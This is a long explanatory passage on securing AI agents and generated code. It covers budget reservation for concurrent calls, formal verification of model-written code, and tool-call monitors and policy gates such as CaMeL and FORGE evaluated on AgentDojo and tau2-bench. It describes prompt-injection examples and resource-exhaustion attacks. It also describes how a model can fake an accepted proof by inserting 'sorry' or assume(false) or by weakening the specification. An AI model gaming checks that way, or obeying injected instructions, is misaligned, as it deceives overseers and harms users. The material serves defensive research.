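Suppose the invoice company runs two copies of its support agent on a backlog of emails, with a shared cap of $10.00. They have spent $9.80, and each is about to make a call that could cost up to $0.50. If the software records a call's cost only after the call returns, both copies can check the total, find it under the cap, and go ahead. If both calls cost the full amount, the total is $10.80. A lock that lets only one copy check at a time doesn't help, because the recorded total stays at $9.80 until a call returns. With *n* copies and a maximum of *m* per call, the overshoot can be almost *n* × *m*, so 50 copies could go nearly $25 over.

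The remedy is to set aside the maximum before the call and correct the figure afterwards:

```python
def reserve(self, maximum):
    with self.lock:
        if self.spent + self.reserved + maximum > self.cap:
            return False
        self.reserved += maximum
        return True

def settle(self, maximum, actual):
    with self.lock:
        self.reserved -= maximum
        self.spent += actual
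```

Now both calls fail the test, since $9.80 + $0.50 is more than $10.00. The invariant is that `spent + reserved` never exceeds the cap. `reserve` refuses any call that would break it, and `settle` replaces the call's maximum with its actual cost, which preserves the invariant as long as the actual cost is no higher than that maximum. Ethereum's advance payment for gas follows the same pattern.

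The software can shorten a call instead of refusing it. Say the model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and each call sends 20,000 tokens and allows up to 16,000 in reply. Each call then costs up to $0.50, with $0.10 for the input and up to $0.40 for the reply. With $0.20 left, the software can limit one worker's reply to 4,000 tokens and refuse the other worker's call. The limited reply may stop mid-sentence.

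Khan tested this on three workers with a tiny shared cap. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, but the software estimated a maximum of 31:

| Method | Cap | Calls allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the total, record the cost afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Reserve the maximum, with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Give each worker a third of the cap | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Give each worker a third of the cap | 100 | 3 | 69 |

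The first method exceeded the cap in all 30 trials, and the others never did. But reserving also blocked calls that would have fit. Two calls would have used only 46 of the 60 allowed, while reserving for both would have required 62. A refused worker could have run if it had waited for the first call to settle, because that call used 23 and left 37. Dividing the cap in advance was worse, because each worker's share of 20 was too small for even one call.

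How much a team loses this way depends on how well it can predict the maximum. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. Counting the tokens with the provider's tool brought that ratio close to one, but added one to two seconds to every call. In a trial with a real agent framework and a cap of five cents, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused the other 18, and spent just over four cents.

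If the connection breaks after a request has gone out, the cost of the call may be unknown, because the provider may have done the work and charged for it or may never have received the request. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime system for long-running agents, reserves the maximum in a permanent record before it sends the request. If it can establish that the call never started, it releases the reservation. If the call completed, it charges the measured use. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum and doesn't automatically resend the request. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that defends against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources. The gateway keeps such a reservation pending until the outcome is resolved.

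In both designs, a broken connection ties up $0.50 of the support agents' budget, even though the call may have done no work. This errs on the safe side, but an attacker who could cause twenty such failures would stop the agents. *Bounded Autonomy* also limits the number of tool calls, their duration and the size of their results, because an operation that uses no tokens can still exhaust a machine's resources.

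### Errors in the meter

All of this assumes that the meter is correct. Sikaroudi's library Concordat, which kept the airline agents from changing bookings without a "yes", also manages budgets. When one agent passes work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's, so that they can't both spend it. Sikaroudi reports that version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so an agent with 10,000 tokens that handed over −5,000 ended up with 15,000. That version also kept running agents that had used up their dollar budgets. Version 0.0.4 fixed both bugs.

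Concordat is only about 850 lines of Python, short enough for the complete analysis that Anderson demanded, yet the error still got into a release. A single rule, that amounts must be finite and not negative, fixes it for every agent that uses the library. Ye and Tan's contract has a harmless slip by comparison. An agent that has used exactly its budget satisfies the resource limit under one formula but violates the contract under another.

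A correct meter can also be given wrong figures. Concordat has no information about model prices, so the application has to report dollar amounts to it. Zhang warns that the counters in Agent libOS don't represent money, since one logical call may include several attempts. Khan's guarantee holds only if the provider reports usage truthfully and doesn't change its prices during the session. He points to bug reports in which usage figures were missing. He also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on the reply doesn't cover.

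The provider is better placed to track spending because it sees every token and sets the price. For an agent that uses a single provider, Khan recommends the provider's own cap over his library. But if a support agent calls two companies' models and pays a third for web searches, no provider sees the whole $10.00, so the company running the agent has to meter the spending itself.

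## Can testing or proof make generated code trustworthy?

A team has to count an agent's spending while the agent runs, but it could look for a missing ownership check before the program starts. This is the best argument for doing without enforcement. If a reliable check of the finished code shows that `get_invoice` never returns someone else's invoice, nobody needs to trust the person or model that wrote it. Unlike the database's row policy, such a check would find the fault before any customer did, and it wouldn't make a report's total too low by leaving out rows.

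*Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with formal logic, accepts an untrusted author only if the final check is sound, meaning that it never passes a wrong result. If the checker is itself a trained model, correctness becomes a matter of probability again. The kind of check therefore matters, because passing one kind can establish something very different from passing another.

### Tests and repeated samples

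An ordinary test establishes that the code gave the right answer for one input. Property-based testing covers more, because the programmer states a general rule and a tool tries it on many random inputs. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this purpose, the ownership rule could look like this:

```python
@given(user=users(), invoice=invoices())
def test_only_own_invoices(user, invoice):
    db.save(invoice)
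    try:
        result = get_invoice(user, invoice.id)
    except PermissionError:
        return
    assert result.customer == user.name
```

Here `users()` and `invoices()` generate random examples. If `get_invoice` lacks its check, the test fails almost at once, since a random user rarely owns a random invoice. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely programmers state what they want, recommends these tests because ordinary tests don't help when the developer and the model forget the same case. But every run still passes if the code skips the check only for invoices from an old accounting system and `invoices()` never generates one.

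*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2026) describes a test that works even when nobody has stated the rule the code should follow. A model writes the same function several times, and a program compares the versions' outputs. If two versions give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. Let *E* be the probability that a fresh version is wrong on a random input, and *I* the probability that two fresh versions disagree. Since a disagreement requires an error in the first version or the second, *I* ≤ *E* + *E* = 2*E*. A disagreement rate of 10% therefore means an error rate of at least 5%.

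With ten versions per task, this method detected about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors and raised no false alarms. Using fifty versions increased the detection rate by eight percentage points. The absence of false alarms depends on each task having exactly one correct behaviour. When Bob asks for Alice's invoice, one correct version might answer "forbidden" and another "not found", and the method would count the difference as an error.

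More importantly, the method can't detect a mistake that all the versions share. If all ten leave out the ownership check, Bob gets the same invoice from each of them and the comparison shows no difference. Models tend to repeat their omissions, so this is likely with permission checks.

Random testing supports a statistical claim. By the formula in the paper, 2,995 random comparisons without a disagreement show, with 95% confidence, that two versions disagree on at most one input in 1,000. However, this applies only to inputs drawn from the distribution the tester chose, and an attacker will choose different inputs.

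### Review by another model

A second model can read the code for suspicious passages or attack the running service. Livshits calls this "fighting fire with fire" and thinks it leaves the most important flaws in place. Those flaws usually take a long chain of unusual conditions to trigger, as in an error-handling branch that runs only under heavy load. A large program has too many combinations of inputs, settings and timing for any tool to explore, so the reviewer stops when its fixed budget runs out.

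An attacker can pick one target, keep trying indefinitely and learn from every crash, while the defender's tool must not damage the live service. A clean review therefore often means only that the tool never reached the fault. The review's result also goes out of date, because newer models may break code that withstood earlier ones.

This argument fits some flaws better than others. Bob can read Alice's invoice just by changing the number in the address, without a chain of rare conditions. Model reviewers miss this kind of flaw mainly because the code doesn't show that invoices are private, and a bigger budget wouldn't change that. Review can't rule out either kind of flaw, but it is still worth doing because the flaws it finds are real.

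### Types and constrained generation

Some tools examine code without running it and can rule out a kind of mistake on every run. The most familiar, a type checker, could confirm that `get_invoice` returns an invoice but not whose invoice it is. *The Specification Spectrum* describes more expressive types, such as refinement types, which attach a condition to a type ("an integer greater than zero"), and dependent types, which can mention particular values. A language with dependent types could define the type "invoice belonging to *u*". If the function that displays a page to *u* accepted only that type, a handler without the ownership check wouldn't compile.

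Software can also apply rules while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, it removes every next fragment that would break a rule before the model samples one. This works well for syntax, where a closing bracket is either allowed at a given point or not. Livshits wants to extend the approach to security with hard rules, such as a bounds check for every array access. He contrasts these with methods that only make secure code more likely. One such method raised a small model's share of secure programs from 59% to 92%, still leaving 8% insecure.

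Most models write code from left to right, which makes security rules difficult to apply during generation. A half-finished handler that hasn't checked the owner may do so three lines later, so a checker can't determine whether to intervene. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which generate the whole program at once, so that a checker can evaluate a rule over all of it.

He offers no experiment, and *The Specification Spectrum* concedes that nobody quite knows how well constrained decoding will work at scale. The ownership check would also require someone to specify which tables are private and who owns each row.

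### What a formal proof involves

A proof covers every input, including the ones an attacker would choose, and it doesn't go out of date when attackers get better models. To produce one, someone first writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. A verifier then combines the specification and the code into a theorem, and someone has to find a proof of it that a machine can check.

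*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. The code keeps two values, the digits still to process and the result so far. For 123, these go from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. Here, the invariant is that moving the remaining digits over to the result will give the expected answer. This is true at the start, and each step preserves it. At the end no digits remain, so the result must be the expected answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote about 150 lines of proof in about two minutes.

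Until recently, few models could do this reliably. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on thousands of formal specifications, asking for code and a proof. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best results on VeriContest, a set of competition problems in Rust. It wrote correct code from 92% of the descriptions, but its first attempt at a Verus proof succeeded for only 14% of the problems.

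In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems from the 1,007 VeriContest problems, in 35 hours and for $1,792. The two results aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one attempt in Verus, while Opus 5.5 worked in Lean and had up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem, although it needed only one check for 71% of the theorems. The researchers also work for Asymptotic, which makes the tool. But when they ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own Verus rules on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, it failed on only one. Finding proofs is therefore no longer the main obstacle for short, self-contained programs like these, which have no users, permissions or database.

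The trusted computing base doesn't include the model that writes the proof, but it does include the software that translates Rust into Lean, because the theorem is about the translated program. Serbanuta and colleagues tested the translation on 19,555 cases from 105 programs and found no difference from the original, which is good evidence that the translation is correct but not a proof.

### How a proof can miss the point

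A model that has to produce an accepted proof may do so without proving the theorem. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and in Verus, `assume(false)` makes any claim after it provable. A model could also weaken the specification to `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. Bursuc and colleagues searched the generated code for such tricks and didn't let the models change the specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if its theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the one their software produced and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

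These precautions work, but they can't help if the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification for `get_invoice` is "every invoice it returns belongs to the user". A function that always raises `PermissionError` satisfies this, since it never returns an invoice. The team also needs to specify that users can get their own invoices. Bursuc and colleagues found problems of this kind when they inspected a sample of successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

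People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with specifications written by experts. They judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. A common fault was a missing restriction. Where the specification was sound, the best agents wrote the program and proved it correct in up to 96% of cases.

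CLEVER scores a model's specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to the expert's. Sosso and colleagues point out that any two specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent, so a useless specification can pass if the expert's is useless too. A sensible specification can also fail if it is based on a different reading of an ambiguous description. When the researchers asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 tasks, it wrote 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched the expert's. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) formalises each requirement for medical-device software several times and treats any difference between the versions as a sign of ambiguity. Like the comparison of generated programs, this can't find a misreading that all the versions share.

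One remedy for the specification gap is to have the user confirm the specification. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, which checks programs written in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user's request becomes a formal query in a language close to English, which the user can read and approve. Astrogator then simulates the generated program with symbols in place of concrete values and compares the program's effects with the query.

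Six models, most of them small, wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 programs that passed the researchers' tests (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 that failed (92%). So 70 of the 347 programs it accepted, about one in five, had failed the tests.

Most of those 70 would have worked under some extra assumption, such as the existence of a particular user account, and Astrogator lists these assumptions for the user to judge. Seven did more than they should. One task was to restart a computer if it needed a restart, and some programs restarted it every time. The query contained "if needed, restart" but not "otherwise, don't", so these programs satisfied it. Councilman and colleagues wrote the formal queries by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably a system could translate English into the right query.

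Amazon's ARc covers that step, though for chatbot answers instead of code. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how language models translate a company's written policy into logical rules. Three models then translate each answer, and ARc approves it only if the translations agree and the answer follows from the rules. The table compares this with methods that simply ask models for a verdict:

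| Method | Unsupported answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations | 10 | 169 |
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Three models as judges, unanimous | 30 | 366 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 49 | 622 |

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% for ARc, but they count every decision except a wrong approval as sound, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers that ARc approved, 10 were unsupported, or about one in 18. It also approved only 15% of the correct answers.

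When people spent several hours reviewing the rules for one airline's refund policy, their work removed both wrong approvals in a small test and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. They also found questions that the policy's wording doesn't settle, such as whether passengers can claim a refund if their flight leaves five hours late and they travel anyway.

Livshits doubts that casual users would do this work. People who let a model write their software tend to accept every change it proposes, so they would probably approve a specification just as readily. His paper came out in February 2026, before the VeriContest result, which makes his worry about programmers having to sort out failed proofs seem less serious. His doubt about specifications remains, since GPT-5.5 wrote only 48% of them correctly on VeriContest and Opus 5.5 was given them ready-made.

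### A proved function and a second endpoint

The specification for `get_invoice` is simple enough to get right, and so is the proof. The function looks up the invoice, compares its customer with the user's name and raises an error if they differ. Its only `return` comes after the comparison, so it runs only if the names match. Nothing changes either value between the comparison and the `return`. If the database finds no invoice, the function stops with an error. So every invoice `get_invoice` returns belongs to `user`, assuming the login code has identified the user correctly and no other thread alters the invoice in the meantime.

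Next week the model adds a search page:

```python
def search_invoices(user, text):
    return db.invoices_containing(text)
```

Bob searches for "Alice" and gets her invoices. The proof about `get_invoice` is still correct, because that function hasn't changed. But the proof covered only that function, and the service's invariant applies to every page.

A fault can also arise between components that work correctly on their own. *The Specification Spectrum* calls this the boundary problem, since verified code has to exchange data with unverified databases, caches and libraries. Suppose a cache stores the page for invoice 1042 after Alice opens it and sends that copy to the next visitor who requests the same address. If that visitor is Bob, he sees the invoice without any call to `get_invoice`.

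To prove the invariant, the team would have to cover every path from the invoice table to a user. The type "invoice belonging to *u*" would help, because the search page wouldn't compile either. But this works only if handlers must send all data through the function that requires the type, and in Python any handler can bypass that function.

### Loading only what passes the check

The search page went live because nothing required a proof about it. In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula published a design that does require one, called proof-carrying code. It lets a computer run a program from an untrusted source in five steps:

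1. The consumer, for example an operating system, publishes a safety policy that states what loaded programs may do.
2. The producer writes a program and adds hints such as loop invariants.
3. A fixed procedure turns the program and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy on every run.
4. The producer finds a proof of the formula by any method and sends it along with the program.
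5. The consumer computes the formula again from the program it received and checks the proof against it. If the proof fits, the program may run. Otherwise the consumer rejects it.

Because of the last step, the consumer doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program is also safe. Finding a proof can be very hard, and no method succeeds for every program, but checking one is mechanical. The producer can therefore be a language model that is often wrong, as long as the formula generator and the proof checker are correct.

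Linux has done something similar for years with eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the kernel, for instance to filter network traffic. The programs carry no proof, so the kernel's verifier follows the possible paths through each one and tracks which values every register could hold. It rejects a program if any path might read memory outside the permitted areas, or if it can't establish that the program ends. It therefore also rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite. A filter that blocks the wrong traffic can still pass, because the verifier doesn't check whether a program does what it was written to do.

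The invoice team could apply the same principle by building a release system that loads a handler only after accepting a proof that the handler sends users nothing but their own invoices. Then `search_invoices` would never reach a customer. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) applies a similar rule while a model is writing code. Each generation step is paired with a deterministic check that must pass before the work can advance. With small models, this raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points, using 1.2 to 2.1 times as much compute. The guarantee is only as strong as the check, which in some of the paper's examples is a set of tests.

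But a release system like this is an enforced architecture, because it is a separate component that applies an explicit rule to every program, whoever wrote it. Anderson's three requirements therefore apply to it. It isn't tamper-proof if the coding agent can edit the theorem, and it isn't always invoked if the agent can deploy an urgent fix directly. It must also be small enough to analyse, and eBPF's verifier, at well over 10,000 lines of C, is already hard to analyse. A mandatory proof means the rule is enforced when a program is loaded rather than at each request. Without the mandatory check, the proofs cover only the functions that somebody chose to prove.

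Proving that generated code follows the ownership rule would take much more work than enforcing the rule in PostgreSQL, which takes two statements. The team would have to formalise the router, the cache and the database library before it could prove anything about a whole page. Proof looks more attractive for properties that the database can't check, such as whether an invoice applies the right tax rate to every item.

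## How does enforcement outside the model work, and what does it achieve?

An agent that decides how to handle each request as it arrives produces no finished program to test or prove correct. Any check on its decisions therefore has to run after the model proposes an action and before the action takes effect.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose Bob logs in to the invoice service and asks the support agent to open invoice 1042, which belongs to Alice. If a reference monitor checks the agent's tool calls, the request goes like this:

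1. The model writes the call `read_invoice(invoice_id=1042)`. This is only text, and nothing happens until an ordinary program acts on it.
2. That program, which engineers call the harness, gives the call to the monitor instead of the tool.
3. The monitor collects the facts that the policy needs. It takes the user's name from the login session and the invoice's owner from the database.
4. The policy compares the two names. They differ, so the monitor refuses the call. If the policy has no rule for a call, a default applies, and the safe default is also to refuse.
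5. The tool never runs. The model receives a short refusal with a reason, and the conversation continues.

None of these facts come from the conversation, so it makes no difference if Bob says that Alice is his wife.

Security specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend this design to companies that already run agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they consider refusing tool calls by default the most critical pattern in agent security. They suggest using Cedar or Open Policy Agent, two existing policy engines, to do this on a large scale.

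### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind, however well someone builds it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which ones for monitors that can only watch a system and halt it. Let σ be a run, meaning the sequence of actions a system takes, and let P(σ) mean that the run obeys the rule. A monitor that watches and halts can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

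- The rule judges each run by itself. A system is acceptable exactly when P(σ) holds for every run σ that it can produce.
- No later action can repair a violation. If the run so far breaks the rule, so does every longer run that begins the same way.
- Every violation happens at a definite point. If a run breaks the rule, some finite opening part of it already does.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, or informally, rules that "nothing bad ever happens". The conditions are needed because the monitor has to decide whether to allow the next action based on the actions it has seen so far. It doesn't know what the agent will do later or what it would have done with different data.

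Both rules of the invoice service are safety properties, because a violation would happen at a definite moment, when Bob receives Alice's invoice or the export job exceeds 512 MB. But a monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Answer every customer within 24 hours" is also violated at a definite moment, yet a monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) therefore refined Schneider's account by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

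Schneider also introduced a way to write these rules down, as automata that move between states when the system acts. The rule "no external message after reading private data" needs two states:

```
   +-------+     read private data     +---------+
   | CLEAN | ------------------------> | EXPOSED |
   +-------+                           +---------+
   Any other action:                   External message: refuse
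   allow, stay in CLEAN                Any other action:

allow, stay in EXPOSED
```

The monitor only has to track whether the agent has read private data yet. It lets an agent email a supplier and then open Alice's invoice, but blocks the email if the agent opens the invoice first.

A monitor can never detect a violation of the rule "every refund request eventually gets an answer", because an answer may still come however long a request has waited. Halting the agent wouldn't help either, because the answer would then never come.

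*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can end the program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action. Suppose every refund must have an entry in the accounts. If a monitor that can only allow an action or end the program allows the refund, the agent may crash before it writes the entry. If the monitor ends the program, it also stops agents that would have written the entry a moment later. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent proposes the entry and then carry out both, or it can write the entry itself. Such monitors can therefore enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

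Refusing one tool call and letting the conversation continue is a simple form of suppression. Holding actions back is harder with agents, because an agent often needs the result of one call before it can propose the next. A monitor can insert a helpful reply to a customer only if it can write one.

Information flow is a different problem because a leak can be a difference between two possible runs, and a monitor observes only one of them. For example, an agent might check whether Alice has paid, then write "Tuesday suits us" to a supplier if she has and "Wednesday suits us" if she hasn't. Neither message mentions Alice, but a supplier who knows the pattern learns whether she paid. The two-state automaton would stop either message, but only because it blocks every external message after the agent has read private data. That rule is stricter than anyone wanted, since it also blocks harmless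 messages.

### Four gates in an airline's booking system

Many business rules don't need this theory, because a gate can check them using only the proposed call and the current database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools are "policy-permissive". They carry out any well-formed call, so without a gate, the only safeguard against a forbidden call is the written policy in the model's context. For example, `cancel_reservation` checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation.

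With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failed runs left the database in the wrong state without an error from any tool. Some of these may not have been silent violations, since an agent that forgot to make a booking would produce the same result.

The researchers wrote four gates, which block cancellations that aren't allowed because of the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken; baggage changes with the wrong price; any change to the number of passengers; and changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. Each gate is a short Python function that reads the call and the database and returns "allow" or "reject" with a reason. It doesn't call a model or change anything.

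| Agent | Runs in each condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gpt-4o-mini result is solid for these tasks because the repetition gave almost the same gain. Nobody has repeated the gpt-5.2 result, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Both models are also old now. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence of how much enforcement would help a current agent, though in 43 of its 250 runs gpt-5.2 still proposed at least one call that a gate blocked.

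Blocking an agent's forbidden actions helps it succeed because the benchmark checks the final state of the database. One forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, but an agent that receives a refusal can still complete the task correctly. The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it passed on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

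The advantage of reading the database is particularly clear in one task, where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across two older models, agents with gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without gates did so in at most one in 16. A better-worded prompt probably wouldn't have helped much, because the agents without gates had the wrong facts.

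Reddy and colleagues then compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, which shows what the agent should have done. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that isn't part of the main results:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Wrongly blocked | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 20 | +3 points |
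| Baggage | 42 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was right only 5% of the time, and a team would find this out only by comparing the gate's refusals with the correct answers.

The paper attributes nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, the only gate whose removal lowered success. This is plausible because the gate blocked something often and was right every time. But the removal test is weak evidence. Removing the gate lowered success by only two points, compared with a total gain of about twelve, and success moved by five points even on tasks where no gate blocked anything.

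The experiment leaves other questions open. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks. They didn't test whether repeating these four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well, and some of the gain may come from the reasons given in the refusals. The gates also fail open, meaning the harness allows a call if its gate crashes. This suits an experiment on task success but is the wrong choice for a security rule. Similarly, if GitLab's sandbox for coding agents can't start, the job runs without it unless an administrator has turned on a newer setting.

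Two further tests help show where gates are useful. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools reject many forbidden calls. With gates, 37 of 64 runs succeeded, compared with 40 without them. The difference could be chance, though a faulty gate that blocked corrected attempts probably contributed. In the second test, on the BFCL benchmark, the gate never blocked anything. These results don't count against enforcement, because the retail tools already enforce rules. A team that controls its tools can put the rule in them instead of adding a gate.

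### Keeping track of where data came from

An airline gate needs to check only the tool call and the database. A rule about private data also depends on what the agent did earlier, which the two-state automaton handles crudely. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) in effect compared this automaton with two alternatives by running fixed sequences of tool calls on real servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

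Under per-call permissions, the monitor checks whether the agent may use a given tool on a given file or address. A session budget works much like the automaton, because reading a secret uses up the agent's right to send anything out. With handles, an agent that reads a secret receives only an opaque reference to it. The agent can pass the reference to another tool, which gets the content if permitted, but the agent never sees the text.

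| What the agent does | Per-call permissions | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to a file without permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reads a secret and sends it to a permitted web address | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reads a secret, then sends an unrelated note | Works | Refused | Works |
| Copies a secret to a permitted private file | Works | Refused | Works |
| Sends a secret it already knew | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
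| Copies a secret that has the wrong label | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |

Handles do best here, but they rule out tasks that require the agent to read the secret. In a related test, they also stopped an authorised user from displaying a classified note. Every method depends on someone labelling the data correctly.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies a similar idea to a whole task. It protects against prompt injection, which works because an ordinary agent reads its user's request and the text of emails and web pages in the same context. CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. If Alice asks the agent to send her latest invoice to the address in her accountant's email, the program might be:

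```python
email = find_email(sender="accountant")
address = extract(email, "the email address for invoices")
invoice = latest_invoice()
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The function `extract` calls the other model, which reads the email but has no tools. If the email says "delete all invoices", no invoices are deleted, because the program has no step that deletes anything and the text of an email can't add one. An attacker might still trick the reading model into returning the wrong address. To guard against this, a restricted interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before `send_email` runs, a policy checks these records. It could require, for example, that an invoice go only to an address that Alice typed or confirmed.

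Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with simulated office, travel and banking tasks. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), they report that it solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The design is poorly suited to tasks where the plan depends on the data. If Alice says "do whatever my accountant's email asks", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email.

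Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, leave the agent as it is and put more knowledge into the monitor. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. People write the policy in Datalog, a logic language in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

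```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first two lines define an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends, directly or indirectly, on a tainted event. Two similar lines define `HasSecret`. The last line blocks an external message if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it. Datalog suits this job because an evaluation always ends with a single answer.

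When an agent proposes an action, FORGE waits until its graph contains everything that led up to the action. It then adds the facts about the call and the user's identity, and evaluates the policy. A denial overrides any permission. This guarantees that the policy is enforced, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are right. An extra arrow in the graph may cause an unnecessary refusal, while a missing one can hide the influence that the rule is about.

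Extra arrows are common because FORGE has no access to the model's internals, so it treats each message from a model as depending on everything in that model's context. Once a single agent has read both an untrusted email and a secret file, the rule above blocks all its external messages, even unrelated ones. This is still less strict than the two-state automaton, which blocks them after the agent reads the secret file alone.

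The AgentDojo results show how much the choice of policy matters. The agent was GPT-4o, and in all four rows the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in itself:

| Additional control | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools from the request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
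| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow policy refuses every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, and the agent fails two thirds of its legitimate tasks. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the recipient or target comes from an acceptable source. It stops nearly as many attacks and lets almost twice as many tasks succeed, but it still lowers task success by 21 percentage points when nobody is attacking. In most settings a company wouldn't accept that loss. The tool filter looks like a good compromise, but it depends on a model choosing the right tools, so its measured rate of 3.1% isn't guaranteed.

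FORGE gave better results on τ²-bench. Three much newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) completed 74.7% of the airline tasks on average without FORGE and 81.5% with it. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points, while Gemini lost 1.5. In retail, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%, which fits Reddy and colleagues' finding that gates add little where tools enforce their own rules. FORGE probably did better here than on AgentDojo because the policies differ. The airline's rules forbid particular actions that are nearly always wrong, whereas AgentDojo's policies restrict ordinary actions because of what the agent has read.

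Enforcement adds little running time. The monitor took less than a millisecond for a typical decision, and airline tasks took 71 seconds on average instead of 67. Elsewhere, most of the delay came from agents having to try again. In a system that searches drug records, agents without FORGE looked up records 40 times without the required approval. With FORGE they never did, and all 15 final answers were still correct. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59 because agents had to get approval after a refusal and repeat the call.

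### One monitor or many checks

FORGE evaluates the whole policy in one place, while the invoice service would spread its rules over a database, a kernel and a gateway. Liu tested whether this difference matters. He listed eight invariants, for example that approval from a person can't replace a missing permission, that nobody can use another user's handle, and that an approval works only once. He then built two systems that enforce all eight. One is a central runtime that every task passes through. The other splits the checks between a gateway and the service behind it, and shares no policy code with the first.

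| Set-up | Successful attacks (of 18) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
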